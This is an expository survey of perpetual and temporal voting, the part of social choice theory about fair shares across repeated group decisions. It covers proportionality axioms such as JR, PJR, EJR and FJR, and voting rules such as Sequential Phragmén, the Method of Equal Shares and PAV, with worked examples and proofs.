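# Proportional representation across repeated decisions: perpetual and temporal voting

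## What a fair share of repeated decisions means

Perpetual voting, or temporal voting, is the part of social choice theory (the mathematical study of collective decisions) that deals with groups that make repeated decisions. Its rules choose one alternative at a time, but they may take into account who won and who lost before. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner 2020) gives the standard example. Five friends have dinner together every week; three of them prefer French food and two prefer Indian. If the more popular cuisine wins each week, they always eat French, and the other two never get what they want. The unfairness lies in the sequence rather than in any single dinner. Over five weeks, a proportional rule gives three French dinners and two Indian ones.

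Chandak, Goel and Peters (2026) note in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* that a bloc of 51% of the voters with identical opinions gets its way in every decision. They give the example of a university department that hires someone every year. If 20% of the staff work on one topic and vote accordingly, they should get at least one new colleague who works on it every five years.

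Whether a minority should have such a share is a moral question that the mathematics doesn't settle. Lackner concedes that it may be wrong to grant one in high-stakes politics, especially where some voters hold extremist views that harm society. The case is easier to make for clubs and committees, partly for a practical reason. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) observes that people who disagree with every outcome may eventually stop taking part.

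### The model

The same n voters take part in all T rounds. In each round, every voter submits an approval ballot, which lists the alternatives she accepts from that round's set, and the rule picks exactly one alternative. A voter's satisfaction is the number of rounds in which the rule picked an alternative she approved. The alternatives and the ballots may change from round to round, so the friends can vote on a restaurant this week and on a film the next.

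This simple model gives every round and every approval equal weight, although a minority may care a great deal about two of the issues and hardly at all about the rest. It also treats the rounds as separate questions. Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting*, distinguish preferences that change for outside reasons (no meat on Fridays) from preferences that change because of earlier decisions (not the same restaurant twice in a row). Voters can express the second kind only if they fill in each ballot after seeing the previous results.

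Rules differ in how much information about future rounds they require. An online rule decides each round from the ballots up to that round, without using the total number of rounds, T. A semi-online rule also decides round by round but requires T. An offline rule requires the ballots for all rounds before it makes its first decision. Friends who meet for dinner with no planned end date need an online rule, while coalition parties that negotiate a whole programme at once can use an offline one. Online rules have less information but offer an advantage in return: because their decisions cannot depend on when the sequence ends, any guarantee they give for every T also holds after each round.

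### Standards for individual voters

Lackner began with three axioms, properties that a rule must have on every possible input. One of them, simple proportionality, applies when n voters decide over n rounds, the alternatives and ballots stay the same in every round, and each ballot approves exactly one alternative. It requires each voter's satisfaction to equal the number of voters who share her ballot, herself included. In the example of five friends choosing over five weeks, the group of three must get its choice three times and the group of two twice. The axiom is a minimal requirement, and it no longer applies once somebody changes her mind or approves two restaurants.

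The second axiom, bounded dry spells, protects each voter separately. A dry spell is a run of consecutive rounds in which a voter approves none of the decisions. A rule has bounded dry spells if no dry spell can exceed some fixed length, which may depend on the number of voters, n, but not on their ballots. Lackner and Maly give the example of colleagues who must regularly agree on a meeting time, where the same colleague should not always have to give way.

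Independence of uncontroversial decisions requires that if the voters add a round in which exactly one alternative has everybody's approval, the rule chooses that alternative and leaves all its other decisions unchanged. Otherwise whoever sets the agenda could influence the contested decisions by adding fake ones. Some quite natural rules allow this. Suppose three friends want French food, two want Indian, and a rule weights each friend's vote by 1/(s + 1), where s is her satisfaction so far. In the first week all weights are 1 and French food wins by 3 to 2. In the second week the French side has only 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so Indian food wins by 2 to 1.5. Now suppose the friends start with two dinners at a place that all five like. Everybody then enters the contested weeks with weight 1/3. French food wins the first contested week by 1 to 2/3 and, because of the two added dinners, also wins the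 second, by 3/4 to 2/3.

Lackner defined a personal quota for how much a voter should expect when preferences keep changing, which the ideas above don't cover. A voter's support in a round is the fraction of voters who approve the most popular of the alternatives she approves. Her quota is the sum of her support over the rounds so far. After five weeks, each lover of French food has a quota of 5 × 3/5 = 3, and each lover of Indian food has a quota of 2. It seems natural to ask that every voter's satisfaction be at least her quota, rounded down.

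No rule can guarantee that every voter's satisfaction will reach their quota. Suppose eight voters face three yes/no decisions, and each holds a different one of the eight possible patterns of preferences, from yes-yes-yes to no-no-no. In every round four voters want yes and four want no, so each voter's support is 1/2 and their quota after three rounds is 1.5. But whatever three decisions the rule makes, one voter holds exactly the opposite pattern and loses all three. The guarantee fails even if quotas are rounded down, because that voter's quota is still 1. With T rounds and 2^T voters, one for each pattern, the voter who loses every round has a quota of T/2 and a satisfaction of zero, so the shortfall grows without limit as T increases.

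Any three decisions produce 12 satisfied rounds among the eight voters, an average of exactly 1.5. That is enough in total, but no rule can spread the rounds evenly. The quota credits each voter with half of every round because half of the electorate agrees with her, but a different half agrees with her each time, and these changing groups have no common interest that a rule could serve. Lackner kept the quota as a measure for simulations, which record how many voters reach it. He pointed to the theory of committee elections as a source for an axiom between simple proportionality, which is too weak, and the quota, which is too strong.

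### Standards for groups

In a committee election, voters approve candidates once and a rule fills a fixed number of seats. If there are ten seats, a group with 30% of the voters has a claim to three of them when its members approve at least three candidates in common. Justified representation (JR) requires that in any group with a claim to a seat, at least one voter approves someone on the committee. For the 30% group, proportional justified representation (PJR) requires at least three committee members who are each approved by someone in the group. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that a single voter in the group approve at least three committee members.

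Bulteau, Hazon and colleagues (2021), in *Justified Representation for Perpetual Voting*, were the first to apply such axioms to repeated decisions. They adapted JR and PJR in several versions, for fixed and for changing preferences, and showed that every version can always be satisfied. They also asked 190 ordinary people which outcomes seemed desirable in simple cases, and report that about half held a notion of fairness that corresponds to the axioms. Chandak and colleagues later added EJR.

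The definitions rest on agreement. A group S agrees in a round if at least one alternative has the approval of all its members. If S agrees in k rounds, its entitlement is k|S|/n, rounded down. So 40% of the voters who agree in half of 20 rounds may claim 0.4 × 10 = 4 rounds. The axioms then apply to every group S and differ in what they count as receiving it:

- JR: if the entitlement of S is at least 1, some member of S approves the decision in at least one round.
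- PJR: the number of rounds in which at least one member of S approves the decision is no smaller than the entitlement. It may be a different member each time.
- EJR: some single member of S has a satisfaction no smaller than the entitlement.

EJR implies PJR, which implies JR. The axioms apply to every subset of voters, including single voters, so voters don't have to register groups in advance. A voter who approves something in every round counts as a group that agrees in every round, so she can claim T/n rounds, rounded down, however unusual her preferences. The rounds that satisfy a group don't have to be the ones in which its members agree.

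Weak JR, weak PJR and weak EJR make the same demands as JR, PJR and EJR, but only for groups that agree in every round. The difference can be large. If 100 voters are unanimous in nine rounds and each approve a different alternative in the tenth, EJR gives the whole electorate an entitlement of 9, so at least one voter must approve nine of the decisions. The weak axioms require nothing in this case, because the voters disagree in one round.

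The names of these axioms have changed, which makes the papers easy to misread. The version that Chandak and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2024 used "EJR" for what is now called weak EJR and "strong EJR" for the full axiom, and it named the PJR axioms the same way. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2025), a revision of that paper, adopted the present names at the request of other researchers. Bulteau and colleagues called the weak axioms "all periods intersection" and the full ones "some periods intersection".

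Rounding matters when there are few rounds. Over two dinners, the pair who like Indian food are entitled to 2 × 2/5 = 4/5 of a dinner, which rounds down to zero, so two French dinners are acceptable. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) also considers a more generous threshold for the weak axioms, the Droop quota, under which a group with more than ℓn/(T + 1) voters may claim ℓ rounds. A group then needs more than 5/3 voters to claim one of the two dinners, so the pair gets one Indian dinner.

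On the profile that defeated the personal quota, the group axioms entitle no group to a decision. A single voter among the eight has an entitlement of 3 × 1/8 = 3/8 before rounding. Two voters who differ in one round agree in the other two, which gives 2 × 2/8 = 1/2, and the four voters who share an answer in one round also reach only 1 × 4/8 = 1/2. The axioms can be satisfied here because no group is large enough and agrees in enough rounds to reach 1, so every entitlement rounds down to 0. One voter still loses all three rounds, as some voter would under any other choice of decisions.

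### Eight rounds and four voters

An example from Chandak and colleagues separates PJR from EJR. Four voters decide eight rounds with these ballots:

| | Rounds 1 to 6 | Rounds 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a, b | a, b |
| Voter 2 | a, c | a, c |
| Voter 3 | d | e |
| Voter 4 | d | f |

Voters 1 and 2 agree on *a* in all eight rounds, so their entitlement is 8 × 2/4 = 4. Voters 3 and 4 agree on *d* in six rounds, so theirs is 6 × 2/4 = 3. Each voter alone is entitled to 8 × 1/4 = 2. The next table shows each voter's satisfaction under three possible decision sequences; the last two are from the paper.

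| Decisions | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Strongest axiom met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, d, d, d, d, e, f | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | JR |
| b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | PJR |
| d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | EJR |

JR lets voters 1 and 2 get almost nothing, because a group's guarantee does not grow with its size. The middle sequence satisfies PJR because in four rounds the decision is b or c, and each time one of the two voters approves it. But they take turns, so neither gets more than two rounds, although a, which both of them like, was available in every round. EJR rules this out by requiring that one of the two approve the decision in at least four rounds, and in this instance everybody is better off under the stronger axiom.

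EJR still protects only one member of a group directly. It protects the others indirectly, because if the member who did best is left out, the rest still agree in the same k rounds and so have a slightly smaller entitlement of their own. The same reasoning applies down to the last voter. For voters 1 and 2, this guarantees four rounds to one of them and two to the other. In a large group, the average guarantee is roughly half of the entitlement, which is less than "proportional representation" might suggest.

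The axioms also don't take timing into account. In the last sequence, voters 1 and 2 get nothing in the first four rounds, yet the sequence satisfies EJR because EJR depends only on totals. But no online rule that satisfies even weak PJR can produce this sequence, because if voting had stopped after round 4, voters 1 and 2 would have had a claim to two of the four rounds and received none.

### Why partial agreement earns less

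A group's entitlement shrinks as k, the number of rounds in which its members agree, gets smaller, and the effect can look harsh. Suppose 30% of the voters agree in three of ten rounds. In a committee election with ten seats, a group of that size with three common candidates could claim three seats. Here the formula gives 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero.

Even JR, the mildest of the three axioms, can become impossible to satisfy under the obvious repair, which is to copy the committee rule and let a group claim the smaller of k and T|S|/n. Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025) show this in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* with an example of six voters and three rounds. Round 1 has 15 alternatives, one for each pair of voters, and each is approved only by its pair. In rounds 2 and 3 every voter approves only an alternative of her own. Each pair agrees in one round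 and makes up a third of the electorate, so the committee formula lets it claim one of the three rounds. But the decision in round 1 satisfies two voters, and those in rounds 2 and 3 satisfy at most one each, so at least two voters get nothing, although as a pair they can claim a round. Under the actual formula, a pair can claim 1 × 2/6 and a single voter 3 × 1/6. Both round down to zero, so every outcome is acceptable.

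Committee elections avoid this difficulty because a group's common candidates remain available until the seats are full. In a sequence of rounds, the alternatives people agree on may all appear in the same round, where only one can win, and later rounds may offer nothing to compensate the losers. Reducing the claims does not solve the problem either. In the 2025 version of their paper, Chandak and colleagues prove that for any fixed fraction below 1, however small, there are profiles on which no sequence of decisions gives every group even that fraction of its generous claim, rounded down. The generous formula can always be satisfied when every round has just two alternatives, so for a series of yes/no questions the standard entitlement is lower than what voters could be guaranteed.

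Chandak and colleagues prove that every profile has a sequence of decisions that meets EJR, though finding one may take an offline rule. They also prove that, with more alternatives, the size condition is tight. Under PJR, a group that agrees in k rounds needs at least ℓn/k voters to claim ℓ rounds. If that threshold is lowered to (ℓ − ε)n/k for any ε > 0, some profiles have no sequence of decisions that satisfies the axiom.

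## Rules that decide one round at a time

An online rule can use only the current ballots and the history of earlier rounds. Lackner used that history to give more weight to voters who have lost. In most of his rules, every voter starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the rule adds up the weights of each alternative's supporters, picks the alternative with the largest sum, and then adjusts the weights. He compared eight rules on the three axioms for individual voters. Here, s is a voter's satisfaction so far.

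| Rule | A voter's weight | Simple proportionality | Independence of uncontroversial decisions | Bounded dry spells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | always 1 | no | yes | no |
| Perpetual PAV | 1/(s + 1) | yes | no | no |
| Perpetual Equality | 1/n^s | no | yes | no |
| Perpetual Unit-Cost | 1 + rounds lost | no | yes | no |
| Perpetual Reset | 1 + rounds lost since her last win | no | no | yes |
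| Perpetual Quota | her personal quota minus s, but at least 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Perpetual Nash | none; it maximises the product of all satisfactions | yes | no | no |
| Perpetual Consensus | gains 1 per round; winners share a deduction of n | yes | yes | yes |

Perpetual PAV, the rule that could be manipulated by adding two dinners, also allows long dry spells, in which a voter loses many rounds in a row, because it counts a voter's wins but not when they happened. After 500 weeks of dinners, each lover of French food has 300 wins and each lover of Indian food has 200. Suppose that one voter from each side then disagrees with the other every week, while the remaining three accept either option. The lover of French food has a weight of 1/301 and her opponent has 1/201, so she loses the next hundred weeks.

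In Lackner's analysis, only Perpetual Consensus meets all three axioms. After each round, everybody's weight rises by 1, and the supporters of the winning alternative equally share a deduction of n, the number of voters. Voters whose weight is zero or less don't affect the result or share in the deduction. French food wins the first week by 3 to 2, which leaves its three supporters with 1 + 1 − 5/3 = 1/3 each and the other two voters with 2 each. Indian food then wins by 4 to 1. The full sequence is French, Indian, French, Indian, French, after which everybody's weight is back at 1.

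A unanimous decision normally leaves the weights unchanged, since each voter gains 1 and loses n/n = 1. But the formula as Lackner printed it doesn't quite guarantee independence when a voter's weight has reached 0. After week four, the two voters who prefer Indian food are at 0. If a unanimous dinner comes next, only the other three have weight deducted, everybody returns to 1 one contested week early, and the sixth contested dinner becomes Indian instead of French. The theorem seems to need a small correction for this case.

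### How simple a rule can be

In *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting*, Lackner and Maly (2023) studied the two kinds of rules that are easiest to explain to voters. In a win-based rule, a voter's weight depends only on how many rounds she has won, and in a loss-based rule, only on how many she has lost. Neither kind can have bounded dry spells. No loss-based rule satisfies even simple proportionality, which is surprising because these rules are designed to compensate losers.

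A win-based rule satisfies it exactly when x·G(x) < (y + 1)·G(y) for all whole numbers x and y from 0 up, where G(x) is the weight of a voter with x wins. The left side is the total weight of x like-minded voters who have already won their x rounds. The right side is the total weight of y + 1 like-minded voters who have won y rounds and are still one win short. Perpetual PAV meets the condition because its left side, x/(x + 1), is always less than its right side, which is 1.

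Proportionality is harder to guarantee when ballots change between rounds. Lackner and Maly considered closed groups, whose members cast the same ballot as one another in each round and share no approved alternative with anyone outside. For a closed group S among n voters, a lower quota guarantees each member at least t|S|/n wins after t rounds, rounded down, and an upper quota allows each member at most t|S|/n, rounded up. No win-based rule guarantees either quota. Perpetual Consensus, the only rule that passed all of Lackner's tests, satisfies the upper quota but not the lower one. It therefore also fails weak PJR, which Chandak and colleagues show is stronger than the lower quota.

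### Keeping every voter's losses low

A voter with bounded dry spells wins occasionally but may still lose most of the time. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, looked for a rule under which nobody loses often. This is impossible without some condition on the ballots, because if one person wants only pizza and another only curry, one of them loses at least half the time.

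Their condition limits conflict, measured by a number C. If each round has at most m alternatives, C is the largest number of rounds in which any single set of up to m voters has no alternative that they all approve. They prove that some rule keeps each voter's losses to about T^(1 − 1/m) · C^(1/m), up to logarithmic factors. With two alternatives this is roughly the square root of CT, so if C stays small, the share of rounds that any voter loses shrinks towards zero as T grows. The proof gives no practical way to compute the decisions. An explicit rule achieves a weaker bound, of order T^(2/3) for two alternatives and fixed C and n. It multiplies a voter's weight by 1 + ε each time she loses and chooses the alternative that increases the sum of all weights least.

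Majority choice does far worse under the same condition. Suppose one voter approves only *a* in every round, a new pair of voters approves only *b* in each round, and everyone else approves both. Then *b* wins every round by n − 1 approvals to n − 2, and the first voter loses all T rounds although she disagrees with each opponent only once. Perpetual Equality, which gives priority to the voters with the fewest wins, can still leave a voter losing about half the rounds.

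Keeping losses few is a different goal from giving each side a proportional share, though. In the dinner example, the explicit rule compares 3(1 + ε)^a with 2(1 + ε)^b, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of weeks each side has lost. Because *a* and *b* always stay close, each cuisine gets half the weeks in the long run, rather than the proportional 60% and 40%.

### Sequential Phragmén

In 1894 the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed a method for electing members of parliament that distributes a load among voters. Lackner and Maly adapted it to repeated decisions. Each decision creates a load of 1, which some of its supporters share, and the rule keeps the highest load on any voter as low as possible.

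Write x_i for voter i's load so far, which starts at 0. In each round the rule computes for every alternative c

s_c = the minimum of (1 + the sum of x_i over i in G) / |G|, taken over all non-empty groups G of supporters of c.

This is the load each member of G would have if they took on the new load and split their total equally. The rule picks the alternative with the lowest s_c and raises each member of the minimising group to that level. Supporters with a higher load are left out of the group. For example, if the chosen alternative has three supporters with loads of 0, 0 and 2, the first two share the new load and end at 1/2 each, while the third stays at 2.

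On the five dinners it works as follows:

| Week | Level for French | Level for Indian | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | French |
| 2 | (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 | Indian |
| 3 | 2/3 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | French |
| 4 | (1 + 2)/3 = 1 | 1 | tie |
| 5 | 1 if Indian won the tie, otherwise 4/3 | 1 if French won the tie, otherwise 3/2 | the cuisine that lost the tie |

The friends get three French dinners and two Indian ones, and everybody ends with a load of 1.

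Chandak and colleagues prove by contradiction that sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR. Suppose a group S agrees in k rounds and is entitled to ℓ of them, so |S| ≥ ℓn/k, but at most ℓ − 1 decisions have a supporter in S. The members' total load is then at most ℓ − 1. In each round where they agree, their common alternative has a level of at most (1 + ℓ − 1)/|S| = ℓ/|S|, so the alternative the rule picks has a level no higher than that.

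In at least k − ℓ + 1 rounds, S agrees but no member of S approves the decision. Each of these rounds adds a load of 1, which outsiders carry entirely. No outsider's load can rise above ℓ/|S| in such a round, so the n − |S| outsiders can carry at most (n − |S|) · ℓ/|S| = nℓ/|S| − ℓ ≤ k − ℓ, which is less than the load of at least k − ℓ + 1 from these rounds.

Because the rule is online, choosing each winner without information about later rounds, PJR holds after every round. Bulteau and colleagues, whose own algorithms for PJR took exponential time, had conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm could find even a weak PJR outcome. The theorem refutes this, since Sequential Phragmén runs in polynomial time and satisfies full PJR. Lackner and Maly showed in 2021 that the rule also protects individuals, since no voter can lose 2n − 1 rounds in a row if she approves something in each.

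Sequential Phragmén can give large groups more than their proportional share. Suppose seven of ten voters always want *a* and the other three each want something different. A decision for *a* adds only 1/7 to each supporter's load, while a decision for one of the other three adds a full unit to that voter's load. So *a* wins the first six rounds, although 70% of six is 4.2 and the upper quota allows only five. Perpetual Consensus would respect that limit. Lackner and Maly attribute the conflict to perpetual priceability, a property which requires that voters with equal budgets could have paid for the decisions and that the budget was no larger than necessary at any step. Sequential Phragmén has this property, which implies the lower quota and is incompatible with the upper quota.

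A more serious weakness appears within groups. Chandak and colleagues give an example with ten voters, ten rounds and the same ballots throughout:

| Voters | Approved alternatives |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a, b |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | a, c |
| 8, 9 | b, c |
| 10 | b |

Sequential Phragmén alternates between *a* and *b*. Voters 4 to 9 all approve *c*, so as six of the ten voters they are entitled to six rounds. At least one of them approves each decision, so PJR holds easily. But voters 4 to 7 approve only the five decisions for *a*, and voters 8 and 9 approve only the five for *b*. The rule therefore fails weak EJR, because none of them approves six decisions.

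### The Method of Equal Shares

A rule that knows T can do better. Under the Method of Equal Shares (MES), each voter starts with a budget of 1 and each decision costs n/T, so the voters together have exactly enough for T decisions. Only an alternative's supporters pay for it. They split the cost equally, except that a voter who has too little left pays what she has and the others make up the difference. In each round, MES chooses the alternative that minimizes the largest payment any supporter has to make.

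Five friends plan five dinners, each with a price of 1. The three who like French food would pay 1/3 each for a French dinner, and the two who like Indian food would pay 1/2 each for an Indian one. French food therefore wins the first three weeks, and its supporters run out of money. The other two then buy two Indian dinners. The totals are the same as under Sequential Phragmén, but here all the French dinners come first. Because the rule depends on the planned end date being right, stopping after three weeks would leave the lovers of Indian food with nothing, although they were entitled to one dinner by then.

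MES satisfies weak EJR. Suppose a group S of voters agrees in every round and is entitled to ℓ of them, yet no member approves more than ℓ − 1 decisions. When MES finishes or runs out of affordable alternatives, some member must have less than 1/ℓ left, since otherwise the group could still buy something it agrees on. She has therefore spent more than (ℓ − 1)/ℓ on at most ℓ − 1 decisions, so at least one of them cost her more than 1/ℓ. Before the first round in which any member paid more than 1/ℓ, every member still had at least 1/ℓ. The group could therefore have bought its common alternative in that round for 1/ℓ each, and MES would not have chosen the more expensive one.

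In the ten-voter example, MES chooses *a* seven times, until the supporters of *a* have spent everything, and then *b* three times. Voters 4 to 7 are satisfied in seven rounds, one more than weak EJR requires.

Under MES, a group that agrees only in early rounds can end up winning none. Chandak and colleagues show this with three voters and six rounds. Voter 1 approves *a* in the first three rounds and nothing afterwards, while voters 2 and 3 approve *b* throughout. The price is 3/6 = 1/2. Voter 1 would have to pay all of it for *a*, but the other two can buy *b* for 1/4 each, so *b* wins the first four rounds and exhausts their budgets. Voter 1 still has her whole budget but approves nothing in the last two rounds, and *b* wins those too because it is the only alternative available. She was entitled to 3 × 1/3 = 1 round, so MES fails JR and hence PJR.

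Sequential Phragmén avoids this because after at most two decisions for *b*, choosing *a* gives the lower load. MES can run out of affordable alternatives before it has decided every round. If it does decide all T rounds, the voters have spent all their money, so any group S has paid for at least |S|T/n decisions, rounded down, whether or not its members ever agreed. The outcome then satisfies PJR, though it can still violate EJR.

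The problem can also arise when no ballots are empty. In another of the paper's examples, 70 of 100 voters agree in all ten rounds, while the other 30 agree on something else for seven rounds and then each want a different alternative. The 70 voters spend their budgets on the first seven decisions. The 30 have money left, but none of them can pay the price of 10 alone. MES stops, and the usual ways of filling the remaining rounds favour the majority again, so the 30 voters get none of the two rounds they were entitled to. It is unknown whether another way of filling these rounds would always restore PJR when ballots are non-empty.

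### The limits of deciding without foresight

Sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR and MES satisfies weak EJR. Elkind and colleagues prove that no rule that decides one round at a time can guarantee full EJR, even if T is known in advance. Their construction uses eight voters and eight rounds.

In the first four rounds, each voter approves only an alternative of her own. Each voter alone is entitled to 8 × 1/8 = 1 round over the whole sequence, so the rule must satisfy four different voters in the first half. If it satisfied fewer, at least five would still be waiting with four rounds to go, and if the ballots continued in the same way, at least one of them would never get a round. Now suppose the four early winners all approve one common alternative in rounds 5 to 8, while the other four voters keep approving only their own. Each of these four still needs a round, which uses up the second half.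 The early winners agree in four rounds and make up half the electorate, so EJR entitles them to 4 × 4/8 = 2, but each has a satisfaction of only 1.

A rule that used all the ballots at once could avoid this problem by giving the first half of the rounds to the four voters who never agree with anybody, and the second half to the alternative that the other four share. The construction does not rule out PJR, because PJR adds up the members' separate wins in the first half.

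The remaining question is whether a fully online rule can satisfy weak EJR, which Chandak and colleagues still listed as open in February 2026. A suitable online rule is known for the case where the alternatives and ballots never change, so the difficulty arises when they do.

A positive answer would settle the old question of whether a committee election rule can satisfy EJR and also be committee monotone, meaning that adding a seat never removes anybody already elected. The online rule can elect a committee if each winner is deleted from the alternatives in later rounds. The first j winners form the committee of size j, so a larger committee only adds names. If a group with a claim to ℓ seats has at least ℓ common candidates, but no member approves ℓ of the winners, then at least one common candidate was available in every round. The group therefore agreed throughout, so weak EJR guarantees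 that some member approves ℓ winners, which is a contradiction. Chandak and colleagues suggest that an impossibility may be easier to prove for repeated decisions, where the ballots can change, but such a proof would leave the committee question open.

### Ranked ballots

All these guarantees assume that voters sort the alternatives into acceptable and unacceptable. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (September 2026) lets them submit rankings instead. Counting the top r alternatives as approved turns a ranking into an approval ballot, but the right r is unclear, so the paper requires the same sequence of decisions to satisfy an axiom for every r.

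Even weak EJR then becomes impossible for some profiles, with or without foresight. Suppose there are two voters, one who always ranks *a* over *b* over *c* and one who always ranks *c* over *b* over *a*. If only first choices count as approvals, each voter is entitled to half the rounds, so *a* and *c* must each win at least once. If the top two choices count, both voters approve *b* in every round, and weak EJR requires one of them to approve every decision. But neither does, because the first voter doesn't approve *c* and the second doesn't approve *a*.

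PJR remains achievable offline when the same r applies to all voters and rounds. No semi-online rule can guarantee even JR, whereas with approval ballots an online rule guarantees PJR. The proof uses sixteen voters in eight pairs over eight rounds. The members of a pair have the same top two alternatives in opposite order. If the top two count, each pair is entitled to one round, so the rule has to serve four pairs in the first half, and each time one member gets only her second choice. In the second half, all members of these four pairs switch to the same first choice. The four members who got only their second choice now agree in four rounds when only first choices count, which entitles them to 4 × 4/16 = 1 round. But the four pairs not yet served need all the remaining rounds, which leaves none for this group.

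A version of MES still achieves weak PJR for groups that agree in every round, even if r can vary from round to round. If T is unknown, no rule can guarantee even weak JR. If r can also vary from voter to voter, some profiles have no sequence of decisions that satisfies weak JR.

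## Planning all rounds together, and what proportionality costs

No rule that decides one round at a time can guarantee EJR, but a rule that has all the ballots in advance can. Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which goes back to an 1895 proposal by the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele, gives every possible sequence of decisions a score and picks the sequence with the highest one. A voter with satisfaction s adds

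1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s

to the score, so each further win counts for less than the one before. For five friends and five dinners, the scores are:

| French dinners | Indian dinners | From the three | From the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6.85 | 0 | 6.85 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.25 | 2 | 8.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 3 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.67 | 8.17 |

The proportional split gets the highest score. Replacing the second Indian dinner with a fourth French one would add 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 and take away 2 × 1/2 = 1. If every win counted as 1 instead, the rule would choose the most popular option each week. Lackner's Perpetual PAV uses the same fractions but chooses the option with the largest gain in each round. Chandak and colleagues note that this shortcut fails even weak PJR.

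The proof that PAV satisfies EJR shows that any outcome violating EJR could be changed to get a higher score. Suppose a group S agrees in k rounds and is entitled to ℓ of them, yet every member has a satisfaction of at most ℓ − 1. For each of the k rounds, we calculate how the score would change if the group's common alternative replaced the decision in that round alone, and then add up the k changes.

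Only voters outside S can lose from these replacements. An outsider with satisfaction s loses at most 1/s in each of at most s rounds, which makes at most 1 in total, so all outsiders together lose at most n − |S|. Each member of S, on the other hand, is unsatisfied in at least k − ℓ + 1 of the k rounds and would gain at least 1/ℓ in each. The changes therefore add up to at least

|S|(k − ℓ + 1)/ℓ − (n − |S|) = k|S|/ℓ + |S|/ℓ − n ≥ |S|/ℓ ≥ n/k,

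where both inequalities use the fact that k|S| ≥ ℓn. At least one of the k replacements must raise the score by n/k² or more, so the original sequence did not have the highest score.

Finding the best sequence is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly on every large input. Chandak and colleagues left voting districts with more than 10,000 voters out of their experiments because PAV took too long. But the proof works for any sequence that no single replacement can improve by much, and a local search can find one. The search starts with any sequence and changes one decision at a time, as long as some change adds at least n/T² to the score. Since the score cannot exceed n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), the search stops after at most T²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) changes. For 50 rounds that is about 11,000 changes, however many voters there are.

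### Groups that agree only in part

EJR counts only the rounds in which a whole group shares an alternative, so it can accept a poor outcome. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) gives an example with three voters who decide three times between *a* and *b*. In each round a different voter approves only *a*, while the other two approve only *b*. Each voter is satisfied once if *a* always wins and twice if *b* always wins. EJR accepts the worse outcome because the three never all agree, and each pair agrees in just one round, which entitles the pair to 1 × 2/3 of a round, and this rounds down to zero.

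*Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind et al., 2025) looks for stronger axioms that some sequence of decisions always satisfies. Its EJR+ axiom takes partial agreement into account. Suppose that in each of at least τ rounds, at least σ members of a group approve the same alternative, though the members may differ from round to round. Then some member must have a satisfaction of at least στ/n, rounded down, unless the rule chooses an alternative approved by the whole group in every round where one exists. Local-search PAV satisfies EJR+ if its threshold is below 1/T² instead of n/T². The search can still finish in polynomial time, and its outcomes meet the satisfaction bound even when the exception would apply.

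EJR+ still requires nothing for a group that never fully agrees, so it also allows the worse outcome for the three voters. Full justified representation (FJR), the other axiom in the paper, rules that outcome out. For any group S and any set of t rounds, FJR requires that at least one member get as much satisfaction as the group could secure for its worst-off member if it controlled t|S|/n of those rounds, rounded down. The group may choose different alternatives to please different members, but the rounds it controls are assumed to be the least favourable selection of that size, so it cannot reserve the best ones. The three voters together control all three rounds and could give each of themselves a satisfaction of two, so FJR requires that at least one of them get two.

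Phillips and colleagues prove that every profile has an FJR outcome. Their method finds the group with the largest claim, sets its members aside and repeats with the remaining voters. It then grants the claims, starting with the groups that named the fewest rounds. There are always enough free rounds, because the groups don't overlap and each takes at most its proportional share of the rounds it named. But the method searches through all possible groups, so it is far too slow for large electorates.

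In September 2026 Teh found a fast method through a still stronger axiom, FJR+. Under FJR+, a group's claim depends on the largest number of its members who approve a common alternative in each round. The sum of these numbers over all rounds is the most satisfaction the group could collect if it made every decision itself, and the group's claim is this sum divided by n. In Teh's example, a group of six among ten voters has largest agreeing subgroups of 4, 3, 3 and 2 members over four rounds. The sum is 12, and 12/10 = 1.2, so some member must be satisfied at least once. EJR+ requires nothing here, because at best three members agree in three rounds, and 3 × 3 = 9 is less than 10.

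FJR+ implies both FJR and EJR+, and can be much stronger than either. In another of Teh's examples, four of five voters split into two pairs in each of three rounds, with different partners every time. Each pair wants a different alternative, and the fifth voter always wants something else. FJR and EJR+ both allow the fifth voter to win all three rounds. Under FJR+, the four have 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 possible approvals. Dividing by the five voters gives 6/5, so one of the four is entitled to a round.

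When a group's claim is a whole number, FJR+ may require one round fewer, unless the group is the whole electorate or its counts are equal in all the rounds where they are above zero. A sequence that meets the version without this one-round reduction always exists, but nobody knows how to find one in polynomial time. When voters form fixed parties, like the lovers of French and Indian food, FJR+ only requires that each party win its proportional share, rounded down.

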